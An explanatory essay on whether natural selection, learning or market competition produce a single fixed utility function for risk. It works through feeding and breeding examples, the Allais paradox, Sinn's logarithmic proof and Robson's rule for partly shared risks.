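# Does Evolution or Learning in Random Environments Produce a Single Utility Function for Risk?

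## What would it mean for one utility function to explain an agent's risk preferences?

Risk preferences are an agent's dispositions to accept or refuse gambles. An animal that feeds in a rich but dangerous meadow accepts a gamble, and so does a person who leaves a house uninsured. Economists usually describe these dispositions with a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number so that the agent always chooses the option with the highest average number. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the idea its modern form in 1944. Biologists face the same problem, because how much food an animal finds and how many young it rears depend partly on luck. Several writers have proposed that natural selection would produce creatures that maximise the average of some utility function. The proposal is appealing because an agent that repeatedly faces gambles,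 and that dies or goes broke if it chooses badly, is under steady pressure to choose well, and maximising average utility is the standard account of choosing well.

People disagree about whether selection or learning leaves an agent with a single utility function that stays fixed for life. Some of the disagreement is about mathematics and evidence, but much of it arises because people mean different things by "utility".

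### Expected utility in one small gamble

In *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, the philosopher Okasha (2011) describes an animal with two ways of feeding. One always brings 5 units of food. The other brings 9 units half the time and only 1 unit the other half, when a predator turns up and the animal has to flee. Both bring 5 units on average.

Suppose the animal's utility is the square root of the food it gets. The safe option then has a utility of √5, about 2.24. The risky option has a utility of 3 half the time and 1 half the time, so its *expected utility*, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, is 2, and the animal chooses the safe option. It would even accept a guaranteed 4 units in place of the gamble, since √4 is also 2, giving up one unit of food on average to avoid the risk.

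The shape of the curve determines the agent's preference. Going from 1 unit to 5 adds 1.24 to utility, while going from 5 to 9 adds only 0.76, so an even chance of losing or gaining 4 units is a bad bet. Any function that flattens as it rises (a *concave* one) makes the agent *risk-averse*, meaning that it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same mean. A straight line makes the agent *risk-neutral*, or indifferent between the two. A curve that steepens, such as the square of the amount, makes it *risk-seeking*. With that function, the gamble has an expected utility of 41, compared with 25 for the safe option.

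A switch from seeking risk to avoiding it is also not, by itself, evidence against a single utility function, because one function's slope may rise over some sums and fall over others. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage suggested in 1948 that people who visit casinos and also insure their houses have a utility function that gets steeper over small sums and flatter over large ones.

### The independence axiom

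A utility function can describe an animal's choices without the animal calculating square roots. Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked when a utility function would fit an agent's preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists their four conditions. First, the agent can compare any two options. Second, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Third, if it ranks B between A and C, it finds some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B. The fourth condition is the *independence axiom*: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the two gambles is identical. Preferences meet all four conditions if and only if the agent can be represented as maximising the average of some utility function.

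The feeding example shows why independence matters. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the animal feeds in the way it chose (heads) or gets 2 units regardless (tails). The possibility of tails adds ½*u*(2) to the expected utility of both options, so it cancels when they are compared. An animal that preferred the safe option without the coin flip must therefore still prefer it.

The theorem also gives a way to measure utility. We can assign utility 0 to 1 unit of food and utility 1 to 9 units. These two values are arbitrary, like the zero point and degree size of a temperature scale. The utility of 5 units is then the probability of getting 9 units, rather than 1, that makes the gamble exactly as good to the animal as 5 units for certain. For the square-root animal, that probability is about 62 per cent, so *u*(5) is about 0.62. Further gambles give the utilities of other amounts.

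Many people violate the axiom. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the standard case in the early 1950s, and a version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a hundred lottery tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many people take the certain sum. The second choice is between 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and 33 tickets that pay $2,500, with nothing on the rest, and many of the same people choose the 33 tickets. The two choices differ only in 66 tickets that pay the same under both options, $2,400 each in the first choice and nothing in the second. Taking the certain sum implies that 0.34*u*(2,400) is greater than 0.33*u*(2,500) + 0.01*u*(0). Choosing the 33 tickets implies the reverse, so no utility function over money can produce both choices.

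### Utility of what?

In the feeding example, it made no difference whether the 5 units were a gain or the animal's whole stock. Usually this does matter, and we need to distinguish three quantities: the gain from one gamble, the agent's total *reserves* (its stock of energy, money or some other resource), and its number of offspring.

Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its reserves, and it must choose between 5 units for certain and a coin flip between 12 and nothing. With reserves of 1, the certain gain leaves it with 6 units, a utility of 2.45, while the flip leaves it with 13 or 1, an average utility of 2.30, so it takes the certain gain. With reserves of 100, the utilities are 10.25 and 10.29, so it takes the flip. An observer who recorded only the gains would see the agent refuse the flip one day and take it another, and would rightly conclude that no utility function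 over gains fits, even though the same function over reserves explains both choices.

The opposite failure also occurs. Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* describes a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about people who turn down small bets. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100, however rich or poor they were. If they maximise the expected value of one utility function over total wealth, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any sum, because a curve bent enough to explain the small refusal becomes nearly flat a few thousand dollars further on. Hardly anyone would refuse all such bets. Rabin suggested measuring utility over changes in wealth from the status quo, with losses weighing more than equal gains. For people who refuse small bets, a function of this kind may predict well where a function over total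 wealth makes absurd predictions.

When the outcome is offspring, a gamble's effect on a lineage also depends on who else is exposed to it. *Independent risk* is drawn separately for each individual, so it averages out over a large population; the chance of meeting a predator is often like this. *Shared risk* affects all individuals of a *type* (a heritable way of choosing, together with everyone who carries it) in the same way at once, as a hard winter does. In *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, Robson (2001) shows that under independent risk, selection favours the type with the most expected offspring, and that the curve turning food into expected offspring serves as a utility function over food. If that curve is concave, the favoured animal is risk-averse about food and risk-neutral about offspring. These two descriptions are consistent because they apply to the same choices.

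When risks are partly independent and partly shared, whether a single utility function exists depends on which quantity it takes as input. Okasha explains that no function of an animal's own number of offspring fits the choices selection favours, but a function of its offspring relative to the population average does.

Robson gives a good reason why utility might depend on food even though selection depends on offspring. An individual has too few young to learn from them which gambles are worth taking, but it eats every day. He compares utility to the scores that the chess program Deep Blue gave to pieces and positions, which it used in place of the chance of winning because it could not calculate games to the end. So the quantity in a biological utility function will often be an intermediate good, and researchers have to establish its link to offspring separately.

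### Does the function represent the choices or cause them?

Even if the square-root function predicts everything the animal chooses, something inside the animal may or may not correspond to it. On the orthodox view, as Okasha describes it, the function only represents preferences and is not meant to explain them. On this view, saying that the animal's utility curve is concave is just another way of saying that it dislikes gambles. The economist Kenneth Arrow called measurable utility in the absence of risk "a meaningless concept".

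Allais disagreed. He took utility to be psychologically real, something a person gets from a certain $5 as well as from a bet, and he thought that attitude to risk was a separate factor in choice. Suppose an agent can have 5 for certain or flip a coin for 9 or 1. Allais's agent first converts the amounts into utilities, then considers their spread as well as their average. It could value every unit equally and still refuse the flip. Okasha retells a story from Bengt Hansson that illustrates the same objection. A professional gambler is offered one copy of a book for certain, or a coin toss for three copies or none, and takes the one copy. The utility theorist calls him risk-averse because he declined a gamble worth a book and a half on average. The gambler is indignant, because he takes risks for a living and declined only because he has no use for a second copy.

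The orthodox reply is that the gambler has misunderstood what a utility function is. That reply is fair, but it has a drawback. Stefánsson points out that anyone who wants to say a person chose an option *because* it had the highest expected utility needs utilities that exist before the choice. Philosophers remain divided. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, holds that the psychological reading is better for describing behaviour, but that advice about how to choose requires the purely behavioural one. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, sides with the economists and recommends the behavioural reading of preference even to those who want everyday psychological explanations.

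Biology gives some reason to distinguish a function that represents an agent's choices from one that causes them. Robson reports recordings that Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz made from the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys, a region at the front of the brain. Many neurons there responded most strongly to whichever of two rewards the monkey preferred, so a middling reward drew a strong response beside a poor one and a weak response beside a better one. Such a signal does not measure rewards on a fixed scale, but Robson's own model shows how it could yield orderly choices. An organism that can only sort rewards into "high" and "low" makes the fewest mistakes if it puts the dividing line at the median of what its surroundings offer and moves the line when the surroundings change. As it acquires more dividing lines, it makes fewer mistakes, and its choices come to match those of an agent with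 a fixed scale. The model deals with guaranteed rewards, not gambles, but the lesson carries over. One function may represent an agent's choices well even though nothing so stable produces them. Because selection acts on what the animal does, the claim at issue is about representation, and a claim about causes would need separate evidence.

### The emptiness problem

Every agent trivially has a single utility function if outcomes can be described in enough detail. Imagine an animal that, with the same reserves, strictly prefers the certain 5 units on Mondays and the coin flip on Tuesdays. No utility function over amounts of food alone fits both preferences, but one is easy to find if the outcomes are "5 units on a Monday", "5 units on a Tuesday" and so on. The same method works for any agent. Let an outcome be the complete history of what the agent does and what happens to it, and assign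 1 to every history in which the agent always acts as it is in fact disposed to act, and 0 to all others. The agent then maximises expected utility whatever it does.

AI Impacts, a research group, discusses an agent that only twitches, and observes that an agent that cares about whole histories might conceivably want to behave in any way. People do sometimes care about histories. A traveller who buys a return flight ends up back at home with less money, but hasn't been cheated, because they wanted the trip.

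So a ban on redescribing outcomes would be too strict. Stefánsson describes how some theorists defend the popular answers to Allais's lotteries by arguing that winning nothing is disappointing when $2,400 was certain, but not in a long-shot lottery. If these count as different outcomes, the answers no longer violate independence. This defence is reasonable only if there is evidence of the disappointment, because otherwise any choice could be defended by redescribing its outcomes.

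The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two responses to the problem. One is to restrict what may count as an outcome, for instance by weighing how well a description fits the agent's preferences against how simple it is. The other is to accept that no preferences could violate the theory and use it to organise what we know about an agent's beliefs and desires. The second response may help a philosopher describe a mind, but it cannot be used to test whether evolution or learning produces a single utility function, because any behaviour they produced would fit one.

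### A test with content

The claim worth testing is that a single utility function of one quantity, named in advance, predicts the agent's choices across all dates, horizons and stakes. The *horizon* is the number of gambles left before a deadline or the end of the process. The *stakes* are the sizes of the amounts at risk.

In practice, an observer would measure the function on some gambles and use it to predict choices between others. Suppose *u*(1) is set to 0, *u*(9) is set to 1, and *u*(5) is measured at 0.62. The animal should then prefer a 70 per cent chance of 9 units, and otherwise 1 unit, to a certain 5, but should refuse the gamble if the chance of 9 is only 50 per cent. For a function over reserves, these amounts are the totals the animal would end up with. It should make the same choices next week, and even if this is the last gamble it will ever face. Extending a curve measured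 on small amounts to large ones requires an assumption about its shape, and the prediction then tests the curve and the assumption together.

An agent can obey the independence axiom every time it chooses and still have no single utility function that explains all its choices. Robson describes a model by Edi Karni and David Schmeidler in which an individual picks one gamble per period, dies if its wealth falls to zero or below, and maximises its chance of surviving to the end. At each date it maximises the expected value of its *value function*, which gives its best achievable chance of survival from each level of wealth. The value function therefore serves as its utility function at that date, and independence holds. But this function can change from one date to the next. In the last gamble, all outcomes that leave the individual with positive wealth are equally good, because it has no further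 gambles to survive. With twenty gambles left, greater wealth may improve its chance of survival a great deal.

In a *stationary environment*, where probabilities do not change over time, a different choice from the same options with the same reserves counts against a fixed utility function. If the probabilities have changed, the agent may choose differently even though its utilities are the same, so the observer has to account for the new probabilities before counting the choice as a failure of the function.

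## When does natural selection favour a single utility function?

Economists have proved that natural selection favours a single utility function in two idealised cases. In one, all risk is independent, so each animal has its own luck. In the other, all risk is shared and every member of a type makes the same choice. The winning utility function differs between the two cases, and so do the gambles that the winners accept.

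Suppose an animal can breed on high ground, where it leaves 1.5 offspring on average, or beside water, where it leaves 3 if the site stays dry and 0.5 (one for every two parents) if it floods. The probability of a flood is one half. Each animal has a single parent and inherits that parent's way of choosing. The safe type always breeds on high ground, and the risky type always breeds beside water.

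### Independent risk

If each site floods or stays dry independently of the others, 1,000 risky breeders will have about 500 dry sites and 500 flooded ones. They leave about 1,500 + 250 = 1,750 offspring, a growth factor of 1.75, compared with 1.5 for the safe type. Chance typically changes the risky type's growth factor by about 0.04 in a population of 1,000 and by about 0.001 in a population of a million. If the two types start in equal numbers, the risky type is more than four and a half times as numerous as the safe type after ten generations.

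So natural selection favours the type with the most expected offspring, however much outcomes vary among its members. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, proved this for a fixed environment, on condition that the population does not die out. The condition is needed because his model allows a population to begin small, when a few early misfortunes could end it.

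The utility function over food is then the curve that relates food to expected offspring. A gamble's value is its average on that curve, so the choices that selection favours obey the independence axiom. Biologists can measure the curve by counting the young of animals that ate different amounts, without watching the animals choose between gambles, which makes the theory easier to test.

An animal without such a function would have to learn which gambles to take from the number of offspring each produced, and it has few offspring to learn from. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example in which learning this way leads to fewer offspring. Option A gives two offspring with probability ⅔ and one with probability ⅓, and option B has the reverse odds. An animal that tries each once and then sticks with whichever did better (tossing a coin after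 a tie) settles on B a third of the time. From then on, its type averages about 1.56 offspring per choice. A type with an inborn preference for A averages 1.67, so its numbers double relative to the learners about every ten generations.

An animal with inborn preferences must still learn where food is plentiful this year. In Robson and Robalino's model, the animal therefore does best if it inherits the function relating food to offspring and learns the local probabilities. In an earlier model by Robson, an animal chooses many times between two options with unknown odds. A simple rule of thumb based on the inherited function maximizes its expected offspring, and an animal that does equally well in new gambles by any other rule must choose as if it used that function. This is probably the best reason to expect one utility function rather than a collection of separate habits, since a habit is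 useless in a gamble that the animal's ancestors never faced.

### Shared risk

Now suppose that all the waterside sites lie along one river and flood together. Every risky breeder leaves 3 offspring in a dry generation and 0.5 in a flooded one. Over one dry and one flooded generation, the risky population grows by a factor of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so its growth factor per generation is the square root of 1.5, or about 1.22. The safe type still grows by a factor of 1.5 every generation. After ten generations, five of them flooded, the risky type has grown to 7.6 times its original size and the safe type to 58 times.

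The average size of the risky population after ten generations is still 1.75 multiplied by itself ten times, or 269 times the original size, well ahead of the safe type. But this average depends on rare runs of luck. There is one chance in 1,024 that no flood comes in ten generations and the risky type grows 59,049-fold, and this case alone adds as much to the average as the safe type's total growth. The safe type is ahead after ten generations with a probability of 83 per cent, and after a hundred with a probability of 99 per cent. Sinn (2003) makes the same point in general terms in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*. A type with the highest expected growth factor has the highest expected population, but its actual share of the population can shrink towards nothing.

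When a type's members all act alike and all risk is shared, the type with the highest expected logarithm of its growth factor wins. This is because a population's growth over many generations is the product of its growth factors, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The safe type's expected logarithm is ln 1.5, about 0.41. The risky type's is the average of ln 3 and ln 0.5, about 0.20, so the safe type wins.

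Sinn explains why repeating gambles over many generations does not reduce the risk in the way that having many customers does for an insurer. The results of independent gambles within one generation add up, so good and bad results offset each other. Across generations the results multiply, so a flood that halves the population leaves every later generation smaller than it would have been.

### Sinn's proof

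In 1993 Sinn and Alfons Weichenrieder used the law of large numbers to argue that evolution selects for maximisers of the expected logarithm. Their argument implies that such a type will almost certainly become more numerous than any given rival, but it doesn't settle whether the rival's share of the population falls to zero or stays at, say, 40 per cent. In a later paper, Sinn sets out to prove that the share falls to zero.

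The logarithm-maximising type, A, has growth factor *a* in a given generation, and its rival, B, has growth factor *b*. Sinn assumes that neither factor is ever zero and that luck in one generation is independent of luck in the next. He also assumes that in every generation the expected value of ln *a* exceeds that of ln *b* by at least γ + ε, where γ and ε are positive constants.

The proof begins with the ratio of A's numbers to B's. After *T* generations this equals the initial ratio multiplied by *a*/*b* once for every generation. Its logarithm is therefore a constant *c*, the logarithm of the initial ratio, plus ln *a* − ln *b* for each generation. Sinn subtracts ε*T* from this sum and calls the result *X*. The mean of *X* is at least γ*T* + *c*, which eventually becomes positive even if A was very rare at first and *c* is a large negative number.

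Because generations are independent, the variance of *X* is the sum of the variances contributed by each generation. If no generation contributes more than some fixed variance δ, the variance of *X* is at most δ*T*.

Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, implies that a quantity with a positive mean is zero or less with a probability no greater than its variance divided by the square of its mean. For *X*, that limit is δ*T*/(γ*T* + *c*)², which shrinks to zero as *T* grows because the numerator grows in proportion to *T* and the denominator roughly in proportion to *T*². Whenever *X* is positive, B's numbers are less than *e*^(−ε*T*) times A's. The probability that B is that small therefore approaches one as *T* grows, while *e*^(−ε*T*) approaches zero.

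In the river example, the gap between the average logarithms is 0.203 and the variance per generation is 0.80. With γ and ε both set at 0.1 and equal starting numbers, the chance that the risky type is still at least *e*^(−100) times as numerous as the safe type after 1,000 generations is at most about 8 per cent. In any real population, a ratio below that means the risky type has died out.

Sinn's version contains an error: he bounds the variance of *a* − *b*, but the sum consists of ln *a* − ln *b*, and growth factors that are close together can have logarithms that are far apart. The numbers 1 and 0.001 differ by less than 1, while their logarithms differ by 6.9. Under his conditions, the type with the lower average logarithm can therefore take over the population. Suppose A exactly replaces itself in every generation. B doubles, except that in each generation *t*, counting from the second,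 it has a probability of 1/*t*² of a collapse that instead multiplies its numbers by 2*e*^(−*t*²). B's average logarithm is about −0.31, compared with zero for A, and the variance of *a* − *b* never exceeds 1, so Sinn's stated conditions hold. But the probabilities of collapse add up to a finite number, so only finitely many collapses happen. After the last one, B doubles in every generation and A's share of the population shrinks towards zero.

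Bounding the variance of the logarithms instead fixes the flaw in Sinn's stated conditions. It rules out such cases, and the rest of his proof then works as written. If the growth factors have the same distribution in every generation, the strong law of large numbers gives his logarithmic result without any bound on variance, as long as the average logarithms are finite.

Another limit of the proof matters more to whether a single utility function exists. Sinn assumes a gap in average logarithms in every generation, so the proof shows only that selection eliminates types that choose differently from A. If the two breeding sites are the only options, an animal that maximises the average square root of its offspring also picks the high ground, by 1.225 to 1.220, and does exactly as well as A. If a dry site gave 3.1 offspring instead of 3, this animal would move to the river while the logarithmic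 type stayed on the high ground, and selection could favour one over the other. Selection therefore determines the shape of the function only as far as different shapes lead to different choices among the gambles that a population meets. As Sinn's proposition makes clear, the logarithmic type must also have arisen by mutation.

Sinn concludes that blind evolution may have produced the independence axiom. This is right in his model, because an average of logarithms obeys the axiom just as an average of offspring does. He also conjectures that Allais's paradox may be a worry only in the unnatural setting of the laboratory, where little is at stake for one's offspring. But animals show the Allais pattern in experiments too, which Robson mentions as an unsolved puzzle, and this counts somewhat against Sinn's conjecture.

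### Survival before growth

The proof excludes growth factors of zero, which Sinn treats separately. He argues that selection gives survival absolute priority over growth. Suppose one type grows slowly but never risks extinction, while another grows fast but has a 1 per cent chance of dying out entirely in each generation. The fast type has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 generations and a 0.7 per cent chance of lasting 500. Its chance of survival keeps falling towards zero however fast it grows. The logarithmic rule gives the same result, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

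This priority applies to the extinction of a type, not to the death of an individual. If deaths are independent, the possibility of leaving no young only lowers the type's average number of offspring. A type whose members each leave four offspring or none, with equal probability, outgrows one whose members always leave 1.5. Sinn suggests that this may help to explain why people and animals sometimes risk their lives for their community, and why people leave so many of their personal risks uninsured.

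The priority also describes what happens over infinite time. Suppose the fast type's risk of extinction is one in a million per generation and it grows 1 per cent faster than the cautious type. After 1,000 generations it has a 99.9 per cent chance of still existing, and if it does, it is about 21,000 times as numerous as the cautious type. If every type runs some steady risk of extinction, all of them eventually die out, so the chance of survival alone is little help in predicting which type is common in the meantime.

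### From offspring to wealth

Under shared risk, selection favours the type with the highest average logarithm of *offspring*. Sinn derives a logarithmic utility function for *wealth* by assuming that the number of offspring is proportional to wealth. He takes this assumption from Malthus, who held that resources, rather than fertility, limit how many children survive. If a parent with wealth *w* leaves *kw* offspring, then ln(*kw*) = ln *k* + ln *w*, and the constant ln *k* does not affect any choice.

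Utility is still logarithmic if the number of offspring is proportional to any positive power of wealth, rather than to wealth itself. With the square root, for example, the logarithm of the number of offspring is ½ ln *w* plus a constant, which ranks all gambles exactly as ln *w* does. Utility is not logarithmic if the curve has some other shape, such as a ceiling. Fertility has a limit, and near it the utility function flattens faster than a logarithm. Sinn takes this as support for Kenneth Arrow's conjecture that people become more averse to proportional risks as they grow richer, although Sinn's own model cannot produce the low aversion that Arrow expected among the poor. Sinn also notes a resemblance to the Weber–Fechner law in psychology, according to which the perceived strength of a stimulus, such as a light or sound, rises with the logarithm of its physical intensity. He calls the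 resemblance a puzzle he could not resolve, and nothing in the proof links the two.

The timing of births also matters. In Robatto and Szentes's *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, animals breed and die continuously instead of in separate generations, and a shared environment raises and lowers their birth and death rates. A population that grows at a rate *r* for one year multiplies by *e*^*r*, whose logarithm is *r*. A fluctuating rate is therefore as good as a steady one with the same mean, so selection favours risk-neutrality about growth rates even though the risk is shared. Disasters that kill part of the population at once need a separate term. Robson and Robalino explain that this neutrality depends on animals of all ages breeding and dying at the same rates. When these rates vary with age, for instance because the young take time to mature, shared risk is again usually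 worse than independent risk.

The two results can give different utility functions for the same animal, such as the feeding animal from the previous section. Suppose its expected offspring equal the square root of its food. If each animal tosses its own coin to get either 9 units of food or 1, the utility function is √*x*, and the favoured animal would accept as little as 4 certain units instead, as before. If a single toss sets the amount for every animal of the type, the utility function is ln √*x*, and the favoured animal would accept as little as 3. Each function fits all the animal's choices about one kind of risk, but a researcher who measured the first and used it to predict choices under shared risk would get some of them wrong. When a gamble mixes independent and shared risk, neither function is enough.

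### Selection among investors

Reinvested wealth multiplies from one period to the next, much as a population does, so we might expect markets to favour logarithmic utility as well. Lawrence Blume and David Easley proved a result of this kind in 1992. According to Sandroni's summary in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), if all investors save by the same rule, those who maximise the expected logarithm of next period's outcome (which gamblers call Kelly betting) eventually hold all the wealth. Sinn's populations resemble these investors because each generation puts everything it has into the next.

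*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) describes a simple market in which one of two events happens in each period and investors buy claims that pay out on one event or the other. An investor with logarithmic utility divides her savings between the claims according to the probabilities she believes in. Suppose the first event has a probability of 60 per cent, and one such investor knows this while another believes it is 50 per cent. The ratio of the better-informed investor's wealth to her rival's is multiplied by 60/50 each time the first event happens and by 40/50 each time the second happens. If the events occur in their expected proportions, this ratio grows by about 2 per cent per period and is more than seven times its starting value after 100 periods. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes's rule for updating probabilities on evidence, with shares of wealth in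 place of degrees of belief.

The 1992 result also implies that if nobody follows the logarithmic rule, the investors who prosper most need not be the ones who predict best. A perfectly rational investor with a utility function that isn't logarithmic can lose everything to investors who follow no rational plan.

Sandroni changed one assumption, letting investors choose how much to save, and reached a different conclusion. He found that among investors who discount the future at the same rate, the accurate predictors prosper most. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible event. Survival in these markets depends only on beliefs and patience, so "attitudes toward risk do not matter for survival", as Blume and Easley (2007) write in *Market Competition and Selection*.

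In a complete market, investors trade claims until the ratio of their *marginal utilities* (what one more unit of consumption is worth to each of them) depends only on their beliefs, their patience and their initial shares. If one investor's forecasts are persistently worse and she is no more patient than the others, her marginal utility rises without limit relative to theirs. When total consumption has an upper bound, this can happen only if her consumption falls toward zero, whatever the shape of her utility function, though the shape does affect how fast it falls. In *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs*, Majumdar (2026) shows that when two investors have the same degree of risk aversion and one makes repeated forecasting errors, doubling their risk aversion halves the rate at which the poor forecaster's relative consumption declines.

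Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a survival index, which is the logarithm of the investor's discount factor minus a measure of how far her beliefs are from the truth. Anyone whose index is below the highest one in the market vanishes. In the example above, the error of the investor who believes in 50 per cent lowers her index by 0.02. If she values next year's utility at 98 per cent of this year's, while her better-informed rival values it at 95 per cent, her index is still higher and the rival vanishes. Investors who are equally patient and equally accurate can survive together with many different utility functions, because those whose portfolios grow more slowly can make up the difference by saving more. Market selection of this kind therefore does not single out the logarithm or any other utility function.

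These theorems have limits. Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, found a counterexample to one of Blume and Easley's general conditions for an investor to vanish, although the simple case with fixed beliefs and independent events follows from the law of large numbers. When the economy grows without bound, the curvature of utility affects survival again. Blume and Easley warn against reading this as selection on risk aversion, because curvature also governs how willing people are to postpone consumption, and the same thing would happen in an economy with no risk. Majumdar reports that Jaroslav Borovička used preferences that separate risk aversion from willingness to postpone consumption, and found that an investor with less accurate forecasts can come to dominate if risk aversion is high enough.

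When investors cannot trade claims on every outcome, optimists may end up with most of the wealth. Blume and Easley give an example with two investors and an asset that doubles the money put into it. One investor knows this, while the other believes the asset triples the money. The optimist therefore saves more, and the realist has no way to bet against her. They start with equal wealth, and by the tenth period the realist has 2.5 per cent of the total.

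Selection continues even among investors who share a logarithmic objective. In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) compare learning agents that all try to maximise the growth rate of their wealth. They define an agent's *regret* as its shortfall in logarithmic growth compared with the best fixed investment rule in hindsight, and prove that an agent survives only if its regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than a constant amount. A Bayesian agent that starts with a finite list of theories, one of them correct, drives out agents that use standard "no-regret" algorithms, which adjust to past returns without assuming any theory. If every theory on the list is wrong, even very slightly, the Bayesian agent vanishes instead.

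## What happens when some risks are shared and others are not?

Most real gambles combine shared and individual risks. A wet spring, for example, floods many of the nests along a river but spares some. For such gambles, neither the number of offspring nor its logarithm is the right utility function. In 1996 Robson worked out what natural selection favours instead, and found that it does not fit expected utility.

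His rule first averages the number of offspring across all members of a type in each kind of year, which evens out their individual luck. It then takes the logarithm of each average and averages these logarithms according to how often each kind of year occurs. If years of kind *s* have probability *p*(*s*), and a type's members average *m*(*s*) offspring in them, the type with the highest sum of *p*(*s*) × ln *m*(*s*) wins. This is the same as maximising expected offspring if all risk is independent, and it is again the same as maximising the expected logarithm if all risk is shared and every member chooses alike. In all other cases, the logarithm is taken after averaging over individuals but before averaging over years, so the rule can't be reduced to a single average over what one animal might get.

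### A worse gamble that wins

Suppose the waterside sites along the river flood together, as before, and give 3 offspring in a dry year or 0.5 in a flood. The hills also have ponds, which flood independently of one another. A pond gives 2.95 offspring if it stays dry and 0.45 if it floods. The chance of a flood is one half at either kind of site. An animal that cares only about its own offspring should choose the river, because the odds are the same and the river gives more offspring whether or not there is a flood. Economists say that the river gamble *stochastically dominates* the pond gamble.

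Selection favours the pond type. Its breeders average 1.70 offspring every year, which gives it a growth factor of 1.70, while the river type's is 1.22. After ten generations, five of them flooded, the pond type has grown 202-fold and the river type 7.6-fold. Even if pond breeders had either 2.5 offspring or none, the pond type's growth factor would be 1.25, still slightly higher than the river type's. In Robson's own example, which Okasha retells, a shared gamble gives 9 offspring or 1, and an independent gamble gives 8.5 or 1. The independent gamble has the higher growth factor, 4.75 compared with 3.

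No utility function that rises with the number of offspring can produce this choice, because *u*(3) is greater than *u*(2.95) and *u*(0.5) is greater than *u*(0.45). Allowing the function to fall over some range does not help either. If the ponds yield exactly what the river yields, 3 or 0.5 offspring, the pond type grows by a factor of 1.75 and the river type by 1.22. Selection then strongly favours the ponds, yet every utility function over an animal's own offspring gives the two gambles the same expected utility. The gambles differ only in whether the animal's neighbours are flooded at the same time, which is not reflected in the animal's own odds.

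### Partly shared floods

The same problem arises when floods are only partly shared. Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely. A wet year floods a certain percentage of the river sites and a dry year floods the remaining percentage, so each animal's chance of a flood is one half whatever the percentage is.

| Sites flooded in a wet year | Average offspring, dry year | Average offspring, wet year | Growth factor |
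|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 70% | 2.25 | 1.25 | 1.68 |
| 80% | 2.50 | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| 90% | 2.75 | 0.75 | 1.44 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 0.50 | 1.22 |

The high ground always gives 1.5, so the river type outgrows the safe type as long as a wet year floods less than about 86 per cent of the sites. Above that, the safe type grows faster. A biologist who recorded only what happened to individual animals would see the same gamble in every row.

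Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014), in *The origin of risk aversion*, conclude from a model of choices between two actions that different environments give rise to different utility functions. Lo inferred from this, in a press release from MIT Sloan (2014), that preferences vary over time and across environments, unlike the fixed utility functions of standard economics, so a large financial shock that hits everyone may make people more risk-averse. The model explains why populations with different histories might have different attitudes to risk, but not why attitudes would change within a few years of a crash, because its individuals inherit their behaviour and never revise it.

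When risks are partly shared, there is not even a separate utility function for each environment, which would still have allowed predictions within that environment. In the row of the table where a wet year floods 80 per cent of the sites, the river is worth a certain 1.58 offspring if all members of a type must choose alike. The utility function *x*^0.67 gives that value. But for a gamble on 3 offspring or none, with floods shared to the same degree, it gives a value of 1.07, while a type that takes the gamble grows by 1.20. An animal guided by the function would therefore wrongly turn down the gamble for a certain 1.1. No other utility function gives both values correctly, because doubling all the payoffs of a gamble doubles the type's growth factor, and only powers and the logarithm scale in this way.

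The number of gambles an animal takes before it breeds also affects how much risk it should take. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* (Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen, 2019) simulates populations that choose between a constant payoff of 1.8 and a variable payoff of 0.2 or 3.8, which averages 2. If the whole population shares each outcome and breeds after one gamble, the variable option is worth only 0.87. But when payoffs from several gambles add up before breeding, good and bad outcomes partly cancel within each lifetime. By the paper's formula, the variable option is then worth 1.32 per gamble after two gambles and 1.78 after five, and with ten it overtakes the constant one. In the simulations, too, a preference for variable payoffs evolved when individuals' outcomes were less correlated and when more gambles came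 before reproduction. We should therefore expect animals to take more risks over a single meal than over when to breed, even if the odds look similar.

The economist Robin Hanson (1997) suggested in a mailing-list post, *Evolved Preferences*, that Robson's result may explain why people worry less about car accidents and heart attacks than about war, ecological collapse or plague. This is a conjecture, and there are rival explanations, such as that people feel more in control when they drive than when an epidemic arrives.

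### Why a type can gain by mixing

So far every member of a type has made the same choice. Suppose instead that all the river sites flood together, and that a share *a* of the type breeds beside the river while the rest breed on high ground. In a dry generation the type's growth factor is 3*a* + 1.5(1 − *a*), or 1.5 + 1.5*a*. In a flooded generation it is 0.5*a* + 1.5(1 − *a*), or 1.5 − *a*. Over one generation of each kind, the type grows by the product of the two:

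(1.5 + 1.5*a*)(1.5 − *a*) = 2.25 + 0.75*a* − 1.5*a*²

The slope of this expression is 0.75 − 3*a*, which is zero when *a* is one quarter. The type then grows by a factor of 1.875 in dry generations and 1.25 in flooded ones. The product is about 2.34, and its square root, about 1.531, is the growth factor per generation. That factor is 1.5 if all members stay on high ground and 1.22 if all go to the river. After a hundred generations, half of them flooded, the mixed type is 7.7 times as numerous as a safe type that started at the same size.

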